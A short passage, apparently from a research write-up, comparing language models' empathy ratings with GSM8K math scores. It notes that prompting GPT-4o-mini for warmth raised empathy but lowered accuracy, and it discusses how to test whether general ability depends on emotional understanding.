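The model with the higher mathematics score also writes the more empathetic replies, though three models are far too few to establish a trend. Within GPT-4o-mini, however, the empathy rating rose from 3.67 to 4.73 and the GSM8K score fell from 91.5% to 86.1% as the instructions asked for more warmth. Predicting this effect from the comparison across models would have given the wrong direction.

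These ratings measure the empathy a model expresses, and the results might differ for emotional understanding. To test whether general ability depends on emotional understanding, researchers would have to reduce that understanding in a single model and then test the model on unrelated tasks. The calmer Gemma doesn't provide such a test, because its EmoBench score didn't fall.
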